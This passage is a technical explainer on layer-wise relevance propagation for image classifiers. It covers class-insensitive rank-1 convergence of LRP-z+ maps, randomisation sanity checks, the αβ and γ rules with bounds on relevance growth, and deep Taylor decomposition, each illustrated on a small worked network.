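| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
| 5 | (0.5725, 0.4275) | (0.5700, 0.4300) | 0.0024 |

Each layer multiplies the difference between the two classes' maps by 0.3. After five layers the maps are nearly the same, both close to (4/7, 3/7), which the matrix leaves unchanged.

The factor of 0.3 comes from the overlap between the two columns, (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). Both send at least 0.4 of their relevance to the first neuron below and at least 0.3 to the second. This shared 0.7 is distributed the same way whichever class the pass began with, so only the remaining 0.3 can preserve a difference between classes.

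The same thing happens when the matrices differ from layer to layer. Every column of the product T_1 T_2 … T_k is a weighted average of the columns of T_1 T_2 … T_(k−1), and averaging brings the columns closer together. If they eventually coincide in a single vector c, the product has rank 1 and turns any starting vector into c multiplied by the sum of that vector's entries. The choice of class can still change this sum, and a negative logit makes it negative, but programs usually rescale a map before displaying it, which removes this factor.

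The running network is too small and too sparse for this effect to be strong. The second class from earlier has logit g = D + E, which is also 3 at (1, 2). LRP-z+ gives it the map (1.67, 1.33), against (1, 2) for the first class. The maps differ because D passes all its relevance to A and E would pass all its relevance to B. Their columns have no overlap, so that layer does not reduce the difference, but the layer below reduces it by a third. Under LRP-0 the two maps are (9, −6) and (−15, 18), with opposite signs for both inputs.

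### The theorem and its assumptions

Sixt and colleagues proved a general version of this convergence. If an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices of bounded size approaches a limit, and that limit has no zero column and no two orthogonal columns, the product of the sequence converges to a rank-1 matrix. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if no row is non-zero in both, as with D's and E's columns in the running network.

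The proof tracks the largest angle between any two columns of the partial product. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces the columns with non-negative combinations of themselves, which stay inside the cone that the old columns span, so the largest angle cannot increase. Except in the excluded cases, if the angle did not shrink to zero, its cosine would have to grow by at least some fixed factor infinitely many times, which is impossible because a cosine can't exceed 1.

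They state that the matrices of fully connected layers satisfy the conditions. The running network is a counterexample, but in wide layers the claim nearly always holds. If each of 100 active neurons has an even chance of a positive weight to each of two upper neurons, the chance that the two share no positive contributor is (3/4)¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion. In convolutional layers, a filter that covers a single position never mixes positions, so its columns for different positions are at right angles and convergence happens only within each position. Larger filters overlap, so convergence spreads across the image, but more slowly than in fully connected layers.

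A theorem about infinite products does not establish how closely the columns align after only sixteen layers. Sixt and colleagues therefore simulated chains of random matrices with layer sizes modelled on VGG-16, treating each convolutional filter as if it covered one position. For non-negative matrices, the angles between the columns of the product shrank exponentially. After seven multiplications, the columns pointed in the same direction to within floating-point precision. Setting half the entries of each matrix to zero slowed this only slightly.

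### Measurements of class-insensitivity

They introduced a measure, cosine similarity convergence, to use on trained networks. They replace the relevance at some upper layer with two random vectors, propagate both downwards under the same rule, and compute the cosine of the angle between the results at each lower layer. A cosine near 1 means that the starting vector no longer influences the direction of the map. The full product matrix and its singular values would provide the same information, but finding them requires too much computation for a large network.

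They used 200 images for each of three networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50 (whose skip connections add a block's input to its output) and a six-layer network trained on the small images of CIFAR-10. LRP-z+ was among the fastest methods to converge, and its median cosine exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network. PatternAttribution converged more slowly, though still exponentially. Apart from LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, almost every modified backward pass they tested reached at least 0.99.

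For one photograph, the LRP-z+ maps of VGG-16 for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically indistinguishable. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical images, measured how similar the map for the correct class was to the map for a random class. Over the whole sample, it was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. Gibaru and Nyiri likewise found that LRP-z+ ranks the pixels almost identically for VGG-16's two highest-scoring classes.

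Using LRP-0 for the fully connected layers at the top and LRP-z+ for the convolutions below helps only partly. Sixt and colleagues found that in VGG-16, the upper layers could then strengthen or weaken whole areas of the map, but could not change which details stood out within an area. In ResNet-50, this combination did not prevent the global convergence. The network's last convolutions work on a grid of only 7 by 7 positions, where a few overlapping filters connect almost all positions.

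Sixt and colleagues give two reasons why users did not notice the problem earlier. There is no correct map to compare with, so users can easily blame an odd explanation on the network. The standard image collections also tend to show one kind of object per picture, and a map of that object looks right whichever class it is meant to explain. Sixt and colleagues accept that the problem may not matter in some applications. For example, low-level features can be enough to detect Alzheimer's disease in a brain scan, because the disease affects the whole brain and the image contains little conflicting evidence.

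### Why the gradient's product escapes

The gradient is also a long product of matrices, but its transposed weights have both signs. A column of the product is then no longer an average of earlier columns, and differences between columns can grow. The same can happen in LRP-0, even though the columns of its matrices sum to 1. For example, the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2) conserves the total but triples the difference between two starting classes. After five such layers, the maps are (122, −121) and (−121, 122).

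The cancellation that inflates LRP-0's scores therefore also keeps its classes apart. Convergence is still possible with negative entries, however. These two maps are nearly exact opposites, so they lie almost on one line, and taking absolute values would make them look the same. Negative entries only remove the guarantee that differences shrink, and whether a particular network preserves those differences has to be measured. Sixt and colleagues found in their experiments that random starting vectors did not align under LRP-0.

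DeepLIFT gives further evidence that the signs are responsible. The tested version tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but lets negative relevance become positive when it passes through a negative weight. Removing this exchange, so that each kind of relevance had its own chain of matrices, made DeepLIFT converge as well.

### The parameter-randomisation test

If a map barely depends on the upper layers, replacing those layers with random ones should barely change it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, had already proposed randomising layers as a general test of attribution methods, because an explanation that stays the same when the learned weights are randomised can't help anyone debug them. In the cascading version, they re-initialised the layers one after another from the output downwards and compared each new map with the original.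 In the other, they randomised only one layer at a time.

They did not include LRP-z+ among their methods. The gradient passed, as did GradCAM, which locates important regions from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but also removes negative values from the backward signal at each ReLU, failed, and its maps appeared not to change at all. Sixt and colleagues later traced part of that result to a programming error that kept the maps identical even when the early layers were random, but they confirmed that the method's maps do not depend on the later layers.

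With gradient × input on the image classifier Inception v3, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The rank correlation between absolute maps stayed high, but the correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost immediately. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the surviving outline to the input, which dominates the product, especially when many pixels are zero. They therefore warn against judging maps by eye, and note that an edge detector, which uses no trained network, produces pictures similar to some saliency maps.

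Sixt and colleagues ran the cascading test on VGG-16 with a wider set of methods. LRP-z+ and the other converging methods kept an SSIM close to 1 even after several convolutional layers had been randomised. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole LRP-z+ map, so they also compared the inverted map and used the higher SSIM. This reversal is expected because a random last layer can make the logit negative, and the map always has the same sign as the logit.

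### Objections to the test

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) disputes what such results mean. Five of its six authors also wrote the original LRP paper, including Sebastian Lapuschkin, then named Sebastian Bach. The paper starts from the finding that guided backpropagation and several LRP variants do worse than gradient methods on tests that randomize the network's weights, but better on tests that blur the highest-scoring patches of an image and measure how far the class score falls.

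Part of their explanation concerns the similarity measure. SSIM compares two maps patch by patch, and one of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C_2) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C_2),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C_2 is a small constant. Two patches of independent noise have a covariance of zero, which makes the factor nearly zero. A method that returned pure noise would therefore get an almost perfect result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so their low similarity after randomisation may partly reflect noise that was there before.

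The other part concerns the network. Randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, and if the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, neither the trained nor the randomised network can. A faithful map should therefore give that pixel a score near zero for both networks. Strong activations also tend to stay influential after randomisation. Binder and colleagues consider two groups of neurons, with every activation in one group at least K times as large as any in the other, and give their outgoing weights random values with mean zero. For groups of equal size and K = 10, when the strong group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group's total exceeds it is at most about 3 per cent. Some resemblance between the maps is therefore correct, and removing it would make a method less faithful.

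These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a check of whether randomisation changes a map at all, and they do not dispute that an explanation should depend on the parameters. They also concede that blurring patches creates unnatural images and that the results depend on how one alters the patches.

Their objections do less to defend LRP-z+. Neither the comparison of the cat and spaniel maps nor the cosine measure involves random weights, yet both show the same insensitivity. The example maps in their reply also come from a mixture of rules that uses LRP-0 in the fully connected layers, so negative relevance is still present where the classes separate. A good result in a blurring test does not show that a map is specific to its class either. In a picture with one main object, blurring that object lowers the score of the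 predicted class, so a map that marks the object for every class will do as well in the test as a class-specific map.

### Subtracting another class's map

Contrastive methods try to recover the class by removing what the maps have in common. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) proposed contrastive LRP, which runs LRP-z+ once from the logit of the chosen class and once from all the other logits together. In Sixt and colleagues' formulation, the method divides each map by its sum, subtracts the second from the first and keeps only the positive differences.

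For the running network's two classes, the normalised maps are (0.33, 0.67) for f and (0.56, 0.44) for g. Subtracting the map for g from the map for f gives (−0.22, 0.22), so after clipping only x_2 has a score for f. For g the signs are reversed, so only x_1 has a score. These signs agree with LRP-0, where the same subtraction gives (−24, 24), and they show again that x_2 favours the first class over the second and x_1 does the reverse. The subtraction doesn't restore the amount of evidence, because the differences always sum to zero before clipping and so no longer divide up the logit.

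In a deep network the two normalised maps may be almost equal, so the difference that the method uses is very small. In the five-layer example it would be 0.0024, but it looks as strong as any other difference once the map is rescaled for display. If the columns have converged to within floating-point precision, the difference is mostly rounding error. Sixt and colleagues conclude that contrastive LRP does not remove the underlying convergence. They also reject Gu and colleagues' explanation that missing ReLU masks and pooling switches cause the insensitivity.

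Contrastive Excitation Backprop, by Zhang and colleagues, introduces the contrast earlier. At the last layer it computes the usual proportions, then subtracts the proportions obtained with the sign of every weight reversed. In the running network, D gets 1 and E, which LRP-z+ had dropped, gets −1, the correct sign. Passing these values down with the LRP-z+ matrices gives (1, −1, 0) in the first hidden layer and (−0.67, 0.67) at the inputs, so x_1 counts against the class again, as it did under LRP-0. But only the last layer's matrix has negative entries, and every layer below it still averages. Sixt and colleagues expect that with more fully connected layers the map would again become insensitive to the class.

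## Rules that weight positive and negative contributions differently

LRP-0 counts negative contributions at full size, so its scores become large when contributions nearly cancel. LRP-z+ ignores negative contributions, so its map can't show evidence against the class. The LRP-αβ and LRP-γ families include settings between these extremes.

### A fixed weight for each sign

Write [v]⁻ for the size of the negative part of a number v, which is −v if v is negative and 0 otherwise. Let z_k⁻ be the sum of these sizes over all contributions to neuron k, so that z_k = z_k⁺ − z_k⁻ in a network without biases. LRP-αβ normalises the positive and negative contributions separately:

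The LRP-αβ rule weights positive and negative contributions separately when it propagates relevance backward through a layer. It assigns neuron j the relevance R_j = Σ_k (α [a_j w_jk]⁺ / z_k⁺ − β [a_j w_jk]⁻ / z_k⁻) R_k, with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0. Here a_j is the activation of neuron j, w_jk is the weight from neuron j to neuron k in the next layer, and R_k is the relevance of neuron k. The superscripts + and − on the brackets denote positive and negative parts, and z_k⁺ and z_k⁻ are the sums of those parts over all neurons j that feed into k.

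The neurons that raised k's pre-activation receive a total relevance of α R_k, and those that lowered it receive a total of −β R_k. With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule is LRP-z+. With α = 2 and β = 1, the first group receives 2R_k and the second receives −R_k, so the total is still R_k.

Notation for the constraint varies between papers. Gibaru and Nyiri put a plus sign in front of β and require α + β = 1, so their weights (2, −1) correspond to α = 2 and β = 1 here. In their 2025 analysis of LRP as a chain of matrices, Binder and colleagues replace α with 1 + β and call the rule LRP-β. Their β matches the one used here.

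### Weights that vary from neuron to neuron

LRP-0 belongs to the same family if α and β can differ between neurons. Setting

α_k = z_k⁺ / z_k and β_k = z_k⁻ / z_k

cancels the separate denominators and leaves a_j w_jk / z_k for contributions of either sign. The two weights still differ by 1, but both grow without limit as z_k approaches zero.

LRP-γ prevents this at active ReLU neurons by adding γ times each positive contribution before normalising:

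R_j = Σ_k (a_j w_jk + γ [a_j w_jk]⁺) / (z_k + γ z_k⁺) · R_k.

LRP-γ corresponds to LRP-αβ with weights that vary by neuron, α_k = (1 + γ) z_k⁺ / (z_k + γ z_k⁺) and β_k = z_k⁻ / (z_k + γ z_k⁺). At γ = 0, these are the weights of LRP-0. As γ grows, β_k goes to zero and the rule approaches LRP-z+. For non-negative inputs, LRP-γ is the input times a modified gradient, which replaces W_l with W_l + γW_l⁺ and the ReLU mask with the ratio z / (z + γz⁺).

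The weights for the running network at x = (1, 2) show which neurons γ affects most.

| Neuron | z⁺ | z⁻ | α under LRP-0 | β under LRP-0 | β under LRP-γ, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 4 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| E | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.6 |
| A | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |

Under LRP-0, E and B have the largest weights because their positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. With γ = 1, no β exceeds 0.6. An active ReLU neuron without a bias has z⁻ smaller than z⁺, so its β_k is always below 1/γ.

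The weights could also vary with activation instead of cancellation. Gibaru and Nyiri propose setting α_k to neuron k's activation divided by the largest activation in its layer. In their notation, β_k is then 1 − α_k, which is positive, so a neuron that lowered k's pre-activation receives relevance of the same sign as k's. B's activation is a third of A's, so B would pass a third of its relevance to x_1 and two thirds to x_2, although x_2 lowers B. When the output is positive, the resulting map has no negative scores, but a positive score no longer means that the input raised anything.

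### Increasing γ on the running network

With γ = 1, D's contribution of 4 counts double and E's contribution of −1 counts once, so the output's denominator is 8 − 1 = 7. D receives 3 · 8/7 = 3.43 and E receives 3 · (−1)/7 = −0.43. The same calculation one layer down gives 4.37 to A and −1.37 to B, and the inputs receive (−0.6, 3.6). The next table adds other values of γ and the map for the second class from earlier, whose logit D + E is also 3.

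| γ | First class | Second class | Difference per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (LRP-0) | (−15, 18) | (9, −6) | 24 |
| 0.25 | (−4.86, 7.86) | (4.21, −1.21) | 9.07 |
| 1 | (−0.6, 3.6) | (2.4, 0.6) | 3 |
| 10 | (0.88, 2.12) | (1.74, 1.26) | 0.86 |
| Limit (LRP-z+) | (1, 2) | (1.67, 1.33) | 0.67 |

Even a small γ removes most of the inflated scores. It also removes most of the difference between the classes, because the inflation and the difference come from the same negative contributions. The score of x_1 for the first class changes sign at a γ of about 1.5. Above that value, x_1 wrongly appears to support the class, as it does under LRP-z+.

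The denominator stays positive at every active ReLU neuron, but the output has no ReLU and can be negative. At (1, 1.2), the output is −4.2 and its only positive contribution is 0.8, so γ = 5.25 makes the denominator −4.2 + 5.25 × 0.8 = 0. The last layer therefore needs separate treatment when the logit is negative.

### α = 2 and β = 1, and neurons with contributions of one sign

LRP-αβ gives a different result because its weights don't depend on the sizes of the positive and negative totals. With α = 2 and β = 1, the pass goes as follows.

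| Neuron | Relevance | Messages to positive contributors | Messages to negative contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 3 | 6 to D | −3 to E |
| D | 6 | 12 to A | −6 to B |
| E | −3 | −6 to B | 3 to A |
| A | 15 | 10 to x_1, 20 to x_2 | none |
| B | −12 | −24 to x_1 | 12 to x_2 |

The relevances are (6, −3) in the second hidden layer and (15, −12, 0) in the first, and both sets sum to 3. The input relevances are (−14, 32), which sum to 18.

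The extra 15 comes from A. Both inputs raise A, so there are no negative contributions to offset the excess, and A passes on 30 after receiving 15. Gibaru and Nyiri point out that LRP-αβ needs contributions of both signs at every neuron, an assumption left implicit in the literature. The proof by Binder and colleagues that the shares always sum to 1 makes the same assumption. A neuron with only positive contributions passes on α times the relevance it receives.

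An active hidden ReLU neuron always has a positive contribution or a positive bias, so the purely negative case can arise only at an output. There, the error also reverses the sign of the relevance. For example, if every contribution to a logit of −4 is negative, the formula with β = 1 passes on a relevance of +4.

The fix is to normalise the side that isn't empty so that its shares sum to 1 for any α and β. A then sends 5 to x_1 and 10 to x_2, and the input scores become (−19, 22), which sum to 3 again. Gibaru and Nyiri use this correction in their general rule, and all later figures for α = 2 and β = 1 include it.

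Neurons whose contributions all have the same sign are rare in wide layers with random weights, but common where a unit adds only a few numbers. ConvNeXt-Tiny, like ResNet-50, has skip connections that add two terms, and its activations can be negative. When both terms are negative, LRP-z+ has no positive contribution to assign relevance to. Gibaru and Nyiri found that the rule lost a median of 45 per cent of the output at these sums. Normalising over the contributions of whichever sign was present prevented the loss.

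### A jump that fixed weights create

Fixed weights also give small contributions too much relevance. In the running network, D contributes 4 to the output and E contributes −1, but E receives a relevance of −3 because it is the only neuron with a negative contribution. It would still receive −3 if its contribution were −0.001 and the output were still 3. Its relevance disappears only when its contribution reaches zero.

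This happens at (1, 2.2), where E switches off. As x_2 approaches 2.2 from below, E's activation shrinks to zero but its relevance stays near −4.8, the negative of the output. The map approaches (−30.9, 35.7) from below and (−6.6, 11.4) from above, both of which sum to 4.8. Each score jumps by 24.3, more than twice the jump of 11 under LRP-0. LRP-γ with γ = 1 approaches (0.63, 4.17) from both sides because E's share of the relevance shrinks with its contribution.

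Gibaru and Nyiri identify this as the exception to a continuity theorem. With fixed weights, the correction for one-signed neurons, and no zero inputs, the map is continuous at an isolated ReLU switch unless the switching neuron adds the first contribution of its sign to a neuron above it. In their small example, the scores jump from (6, 2, 2) to (22, −16, 4).

### How absolute relevance grows with depth

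Conservation fixes the difference between the positive and negative relevance in a layer but not their sizes. Let P be the sum of the positive relevances and N the size of the sum of the negative ones. The next layer down can have at most αP + βN of positive relevance and βP + αN of negative relevance. Their difference is still P − N, but their total is (α + β)(P + N). After L layers, the absolute relevances therefore sum to at most

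(α + β)^L |f(x)|.

Gibaru and Nyiri give the same bound for weights that vary between neurons, using the largest sum of absolute weights at any neuron and the length of the longest path.

In the running network with α = 2 and β = 1, the absolute sum can grow by at most a factor of 3 per layer, and the sums are 3, 9, 27 and 41. The first two steps reach this bound. In the last step, A has no negative contributions and its messages to x_1 partly cancel B's, so the sum is well below 81. LRP-0 has no such bound, but its sums here are smaller: 3, 5, 15 and 33. Compared with LRP-0, the fixed weights reduce growth at E and B, where LRP-0's weights are larger, and increase it at the output and D, where LRP-0's weights are smaller.

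The bound is too loose to be informative for a deep network. If each of ConvNeXt-Tiny's 18 blocks is counted as only one layer, a factor of 3 per layer would allow an absolute relevance of 387 million times the output. Gibaru and Nyiri measured a median of 21 times. On VGG-16 they found that an average of 20 per cent of the relevance in the pixel maps was negative and that the biases absorbed 32 per cent of the output, so the absolute pixel relevance was only slightly larger than the output. Messages of opposite sign usually meet at the same lower neuron and cancel, and the bound does not account for this.

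### Bounds for one layer and for the whole chain

Binder and colleagues study the same growth through the share matrices. The largest singular value of a matrix is the most by which it can stretch a vector. They prove that for an LRP-β layer with R output neurons, this value is at most

√R · √((1 + β)² + β²) ≤ √R (1 + √2 β).

The proof bounds the squared length of each column separately. Each column holds one neuron's shares, which are proportions multiplied by 1 + β for positive entries and by −β for negative ones. A proportion is never larger than 1, so squaring it can't increase it, and the squared length of the column is at most (1 + β)² + β². Adding the squared lengths of R such columns gives the bound.

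For the layer below D and E, the columns with β = 1 are (2, −1, 0) and (−1, 2, 0). The largest singular value is 3, and the bounds are 3.16 and 3.41, so the bounds can be close for a single small layer. They are not close for a chain of layers, because each layer multiplies the bound by √R. With β = 0, the scores are non-negative and sum to 1 if the pass starts at 1, but the bound for ten layers of 1,000 neurons is still 10¹⁵.

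Binder and colleagues argue that some dependence on the number of outputs is unavoidable. Their calculation proves that the largest singular value of every conserving layer with S inputs and R outputs is at least √(R/S). They state that √(R/S) is itself a singular value, but this is false in the example, where √(2/3) ≈ 0.82 and the singular values are 3 and 1.

If the backward pass starts with non-negative output weights that sum to 1, then after t layers with β > 0 the positive scores sum to at most 2^(t−1) (1 + β)^t and the negative scores sum to at least −2^(t−1) β (1 + β)^(t−1). These bounds do not depend on layer width.

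The bounds can be tightened because the proof rounds up at each layer. Since P − N stays at 1, the recursion for P and N gives bounds of ((1 + 2β)^t + 1)/2 for the positive sum and −((1 + 2β)^t − 1)/2 for the negative sum. The following table compares both sets of bounds with the running network's relevances for β = 1, divided by its output of 3.

| Layers passed | Positive sum | Published bound | Tighter bound | Negative sum | Published bound | Tighter bound |
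|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| 3 | 7.33 | 32 | 14 | −6.33 | −16 | −13 |

To keep the denominators in LRP-γ away from zero, Binder and colleagues assume that γ > 1 and that z⁻/√γ < z⁺ at every neuron with a positive contribution. Their bound still doubles at each layer however large γ is, even though LRP-γ approaches LRP-z+, whose scores always sum to 1, as γ grows. In a ReLU network without biases, every active neuron meets the condition, and the limit of 1/γ on β_k gives a much tighter bound. For a positive output, the absolute scores sum to at most (1 + 2/γ)^t. With γ = 100 and 16 layers, this is 1.37, whereas the published bound on the positive scores alone is about 170,000.

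### Why the size of the weights drops out

The LRP-β bounds do not depend on the weights. Multiplying W_2 by 10 makes every contribution to D and E ten times as large but leaves their proportions unchanged. It also makes the corresponding factor in the gradient ten times as large, and the usual bound on the gradient is the product of the largest singular values of all the weight matrices.

Under both LRP-β and LRP-0, the shares stay the same when a whole layer is multiplied by 10, but the two rules differ when contributions cancel. In the distractor neuron ReLU(x_1 − x_2), the LRP-0 shares grow without limit as the inputs get closer to each other, while the LRP-β shares with β = 1 are always 2 and −1. LRP-ε limits each share to the size of the contribution divided by ε, so the limit depends on the weights.

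Binder and colleagues bound the width of the gradient's range in a ReLU network by 2 times the product of the weight norms. Their bound for LRP-β with n layers, 2^(n−1) (1 + 2β)(1 + β)^(n−1), doesn't depend on the weights, but it isn't always smaller. For the running network with β = 1, the bounds are about 71 and 48. Multiplying all three weight matrices by 10 raises the gradient bound to about 71,000 and leaves the LRP-β bound at 48, but if every weight norm were 1, the gradient bound would be only 2. The bounds also have different units, because a gradient is a rate of change and relevance is a share of the output. If the LRP pass starts from the logit instead of 1, its range has to be multiplied by the logit, so it depends on the weights again.

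When the network's weights are randomised, convergence to rank 1 explains the similarity of the LRP-z+ maps more directly than independence from the weight norms does. Binder and colleagues suggest that this independence is why LRP maps change so little, but it limits only the size of the scores, so two maps with very different patterns can both satisfy the limit.

### Averaging maps over noisy inputs

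The range of the scores matters to users who average several maps, because it affects how many maps they need before the average settles. SmoothGrad, for example, adds random noise to copies of an input and averages their gradient maps, and SmoothLRP does the same with relevance maps. In medical imaging, researchers often average over copies with slightly altered colours.

Binder and colleagues answer it with Hoeffding's inequality. If every score lies in an interval of width r, the average of m independent scores differs from its expected value by t or more with a probability of at most 2 exp(−2mt²/r²). To keep the error below t with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to use

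m = r² ln(2/δ) / (2t²).

For every method, the error shrinks like 1/√m, where m is the number of copies, so the methods differ only in r. For β = 0, r is 1, and 185 copies are enough to keep the error in any one score below 0.1 with 95 per cent probability. For β = 1 and three layers, r is 48 and the formula gives about 425,000 copies. With sixteen layers, r exceeds 3 billion. The inequality gives a sufficient number of copies, but fewer may be enough, so the result is too loose to use for choosing m when β is above zero.

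They therefore measured convergence on 1,000 ImageNet images with two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-V2-S, and a transformer, Swin-V2-Tiny. For each image, they averaged the maps of two separate sets of 25, 50 or 100 altered copies and computed the distance between the two averages. A small distance means the average has converged. They ignored biases in the backward pass for LRP-β.

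Without rescaling, the squared gradient's distances were between 69 and 78,000 times those of LRP-β. Binder and colleagues recognise that most of this difference could come from the maps' different scales, so they repeated the comparison after scaling each average to length 1. The table gives the squared gradient's median distance divided by LRP's, for 50 copies with Gaussian noise. A value above 1 means LRP settled faster.

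| Network | β = 0 | β = 1 | γ = 1,000 | γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 4.0 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny | 4.1 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The advantage is now modest. On ResNet-50, β = 1 has little advantage now and had none with 25 copies. Some advantage is expected for β = 0 because its maps barely depend on the upper layers, so fast convergence alone doesn't indicate a good explanation.

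The exception is the Swin transformer, where LRP-γ's averages settled more slowly than the gradient's even at γ = 1,000, although LRP-γ approaches LRP-β with β = 0 as γ grows. Swin uses GELUs, which pass on a signal when the pre-activation is negative, so z⁻ can be much larger in magnitude than z⁺ at a neuron that carries relevance. The denominator z + γz⁺ is close to zero when z⁻ is about 1 + γ times z⁺ in magnitude. This could explain the slow convergence, but Binder and colleagues did not check whether their condition on γ held. At γ = 100, they found that the mean distance was often above the median, which suggests that a few images had very unstable maps.

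### Choosing β and γ

Binder and colleagues presented the work at the CVPR computer-vision conference in June 2026, with an added experiment on β and γ. As in the ConvNeXt-Tiny comparison, they removed the most relevant parts of each image first and measured how far the class score fell, averaging over 1,000 ImageNet images for each of the three networks. They report that faithfulness deteriorated when β was too high or γ too low. A higher β or a lower γ gives more weight to negative contributions, which lets relevance of opposite signs build up.

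How large γ must be depends on the network. For Swin, Binder and colleagues show a map with γ = 10 as an example of a poor choice and one with γ = 1,000 as an appropriate choice. In the running network, γ = 10 already gives nearly the same map as LRP-z+. The condition behind their bounds may explain the difference. With γ = 10, it holds only where the negative contributions are less than 3.2 times the positive ones, while γ = 1,000 raises that limit to 32 times. In active ReLU neurons without biases, the negative contributions never exceed the positive ones, but in transformer neurons they can.

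As with the blurring tests discussed earlier, a good result here doesn't show that a map is specific to its class. Giving negative contributions more weight doesn't ensure class specificity either. On VGG-16, Gibaru and Nyiri compared the absolute values of the maps for the two highest-scoring classes. The rank correlation between the two maps was 1.00 with α = 2 and β = 1, the same as for LRP-z+, and 0.76 for LRP-0.

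## Attempts to derive the propagation rules from a principle

The chain rule determines every gate in the gradient's backward pass. LRP changes those gates, and some of its rules also change the weights, but conservation alone does not determine these changes. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) acknowledged in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the choice among the original rules had been mainly heuristic. All five had worked on the original LRP paper, and they tried to derive the rules from Taylor expansions.

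### Expanding the output around a root point

A root point x̃ is an input at which the output is zero. If x̃ lies in the same linear region as x, the first-order Taylor expansion is exact:

f(x) = Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i) (x_i − x̃_i).

The terms of the sum can serve as relevances. Montavon and colleagues illustrate a good root point x̃ with a photograph in which only a building is blurred, so the difference x − x̃ contains just the building.

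In the running network at (1, 2), the gradient is (−15, 9), and the roots in the linear region lie on the line x_2 = (5/3)x_1.

| Root point | Description | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Origin, at the tip of the region | (−15, 18) |
| (1.15, 1.91) | Nearest root | (2.21, 0.79) |
| (1, 1.67) | Only x_2 changes | (0, 3) |
| (1.2, 2) | Only x_1 changes | (3, 0) |

All four maps sum to 3. Moving the root along the line gives every pair of scores that sums to 3, provided the first score is at least −15.

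Montavon and colleagues prefer the nearest root because it changes the input least. For a smooth function, it also gives no negative scores. But finding it in a deep network requires a slow optimisation that may fail, and a root in another linear region leaves an error in the expansion. Their method, deep Taylor decomposition, therefore expands the relevance of each neuron separately, as a function of the activations one layer down, and passes the resulting terms to that layer.

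### The positive rule for one ReLU neuron

Consider a ReLU neuron k with a bias of zero or less, whose relevance equals its activation. To find a root, start at the lower activations a_j and subtract a multiple t of some direction v. This lowers the pre-activation by t Σ_j v_j w_jk, so it reaches zero when t = z_k / Σ_j v_j w_jk. The Taylor term for neuron j is w_jk times the distance moved, t v_j, and the message to j is therefore

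(v_j w_jk / Σ_i v_i w_ik) R_k.

*Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2016) uses this formula to show that each rule corresponds to a search direction v. For LRP-z+, v_j is a_j if w_jk is positive and 0 otherwise, so the search shrinks the activations that raise k and leaves the others unchanged. If it continued until those activations reached zero, only negative contributions and the bias would remain, so the pre-activation must reach zero somewhere on the way. That point is the root, and it has no negative activations, as the ReLUs below require. Substituting this v into the formula gives a_j [w_jk]⁺ / z_k⁺, the share under LRP-z+.

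A positive bias could keep the neuron active along the whole path, leaving no root to find. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* therefore recommends forcing biases to be zero or negative during training.

Setting v = a gives LRP-0. Without a bias, its root is the origin. This agrees with *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), which describes LRP-0 and gradient × input as methods with an implicit reference value of zero. LRP-γ also fits the formula, with v_j = (1 + γ)a_j for positive weights and v_j = a_j for the rest.

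Neuron B of the running network has weights (3, −1), inputs (1, 2) and a pre-activation of 1. The last two rules in the table are for input layers.

| Rule | Direction | Root | Share of x_1 | Share of x_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (1, 2) | (0, 0) | 3 | −2 |
| LRP-z+ | (1, 0) | (0.67, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| w² | (3, −1) | (0.7, 2.1) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| zᴮ, inputs from 0 to 3 | (1, −1) | (0.75, 2.25) | 0.75 | 0.25 |

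Requiring a non-negative root is not enough to determine LRP-z+, since every root in the table is non-negative. Requiring non-negative shares as well is still not enough, because the root (1, 3) meets both requirements but gives all of B's relevance to x_2, the input that lowers B. LRP-z+ follows only from the decision to search for a root by moving the positively contributing inputs towards the origin, a direction that Montavon and colleagues concede may not be optimal.

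### Rules for the input layer

Inputs need not be non-negative, so the first layer allows other searches. If an input can take any real value, the nearest root lies in the direction of the weights. Setting v_i = w_ik gives the w² rule:

R_i = Σ_k (w_ik² / Σ_j w_jk²) R_k.

Pixels usually have a smallest value l_i ≤ 0 and a largest value h_i ≥ 0. The zᴮ rule moves inputs with positive weights towards l_i and inputs with negative weights towards h_i, so that the root remains a possible image. The share of input i is proportional to

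(x_i − l_i)[w_ik]⁺ + (h_i − x_i)[w_ik]⁻,

and dividing by the sum of this expression over all inputs makes the shares add up to 1. Neither term can be negative.

In the running example, LRP-z+ assigns the entire relevance of 3 to unit A, whose weights are (1, 1). The w² rule then distributes it to the inputs as (1.5, 1.5). The zᴮ rule gives (1, 2) if the allowed input range is 0 to 3, the same as LRP-z+, but (1.2, 1.8) if the range is −1 to 3.

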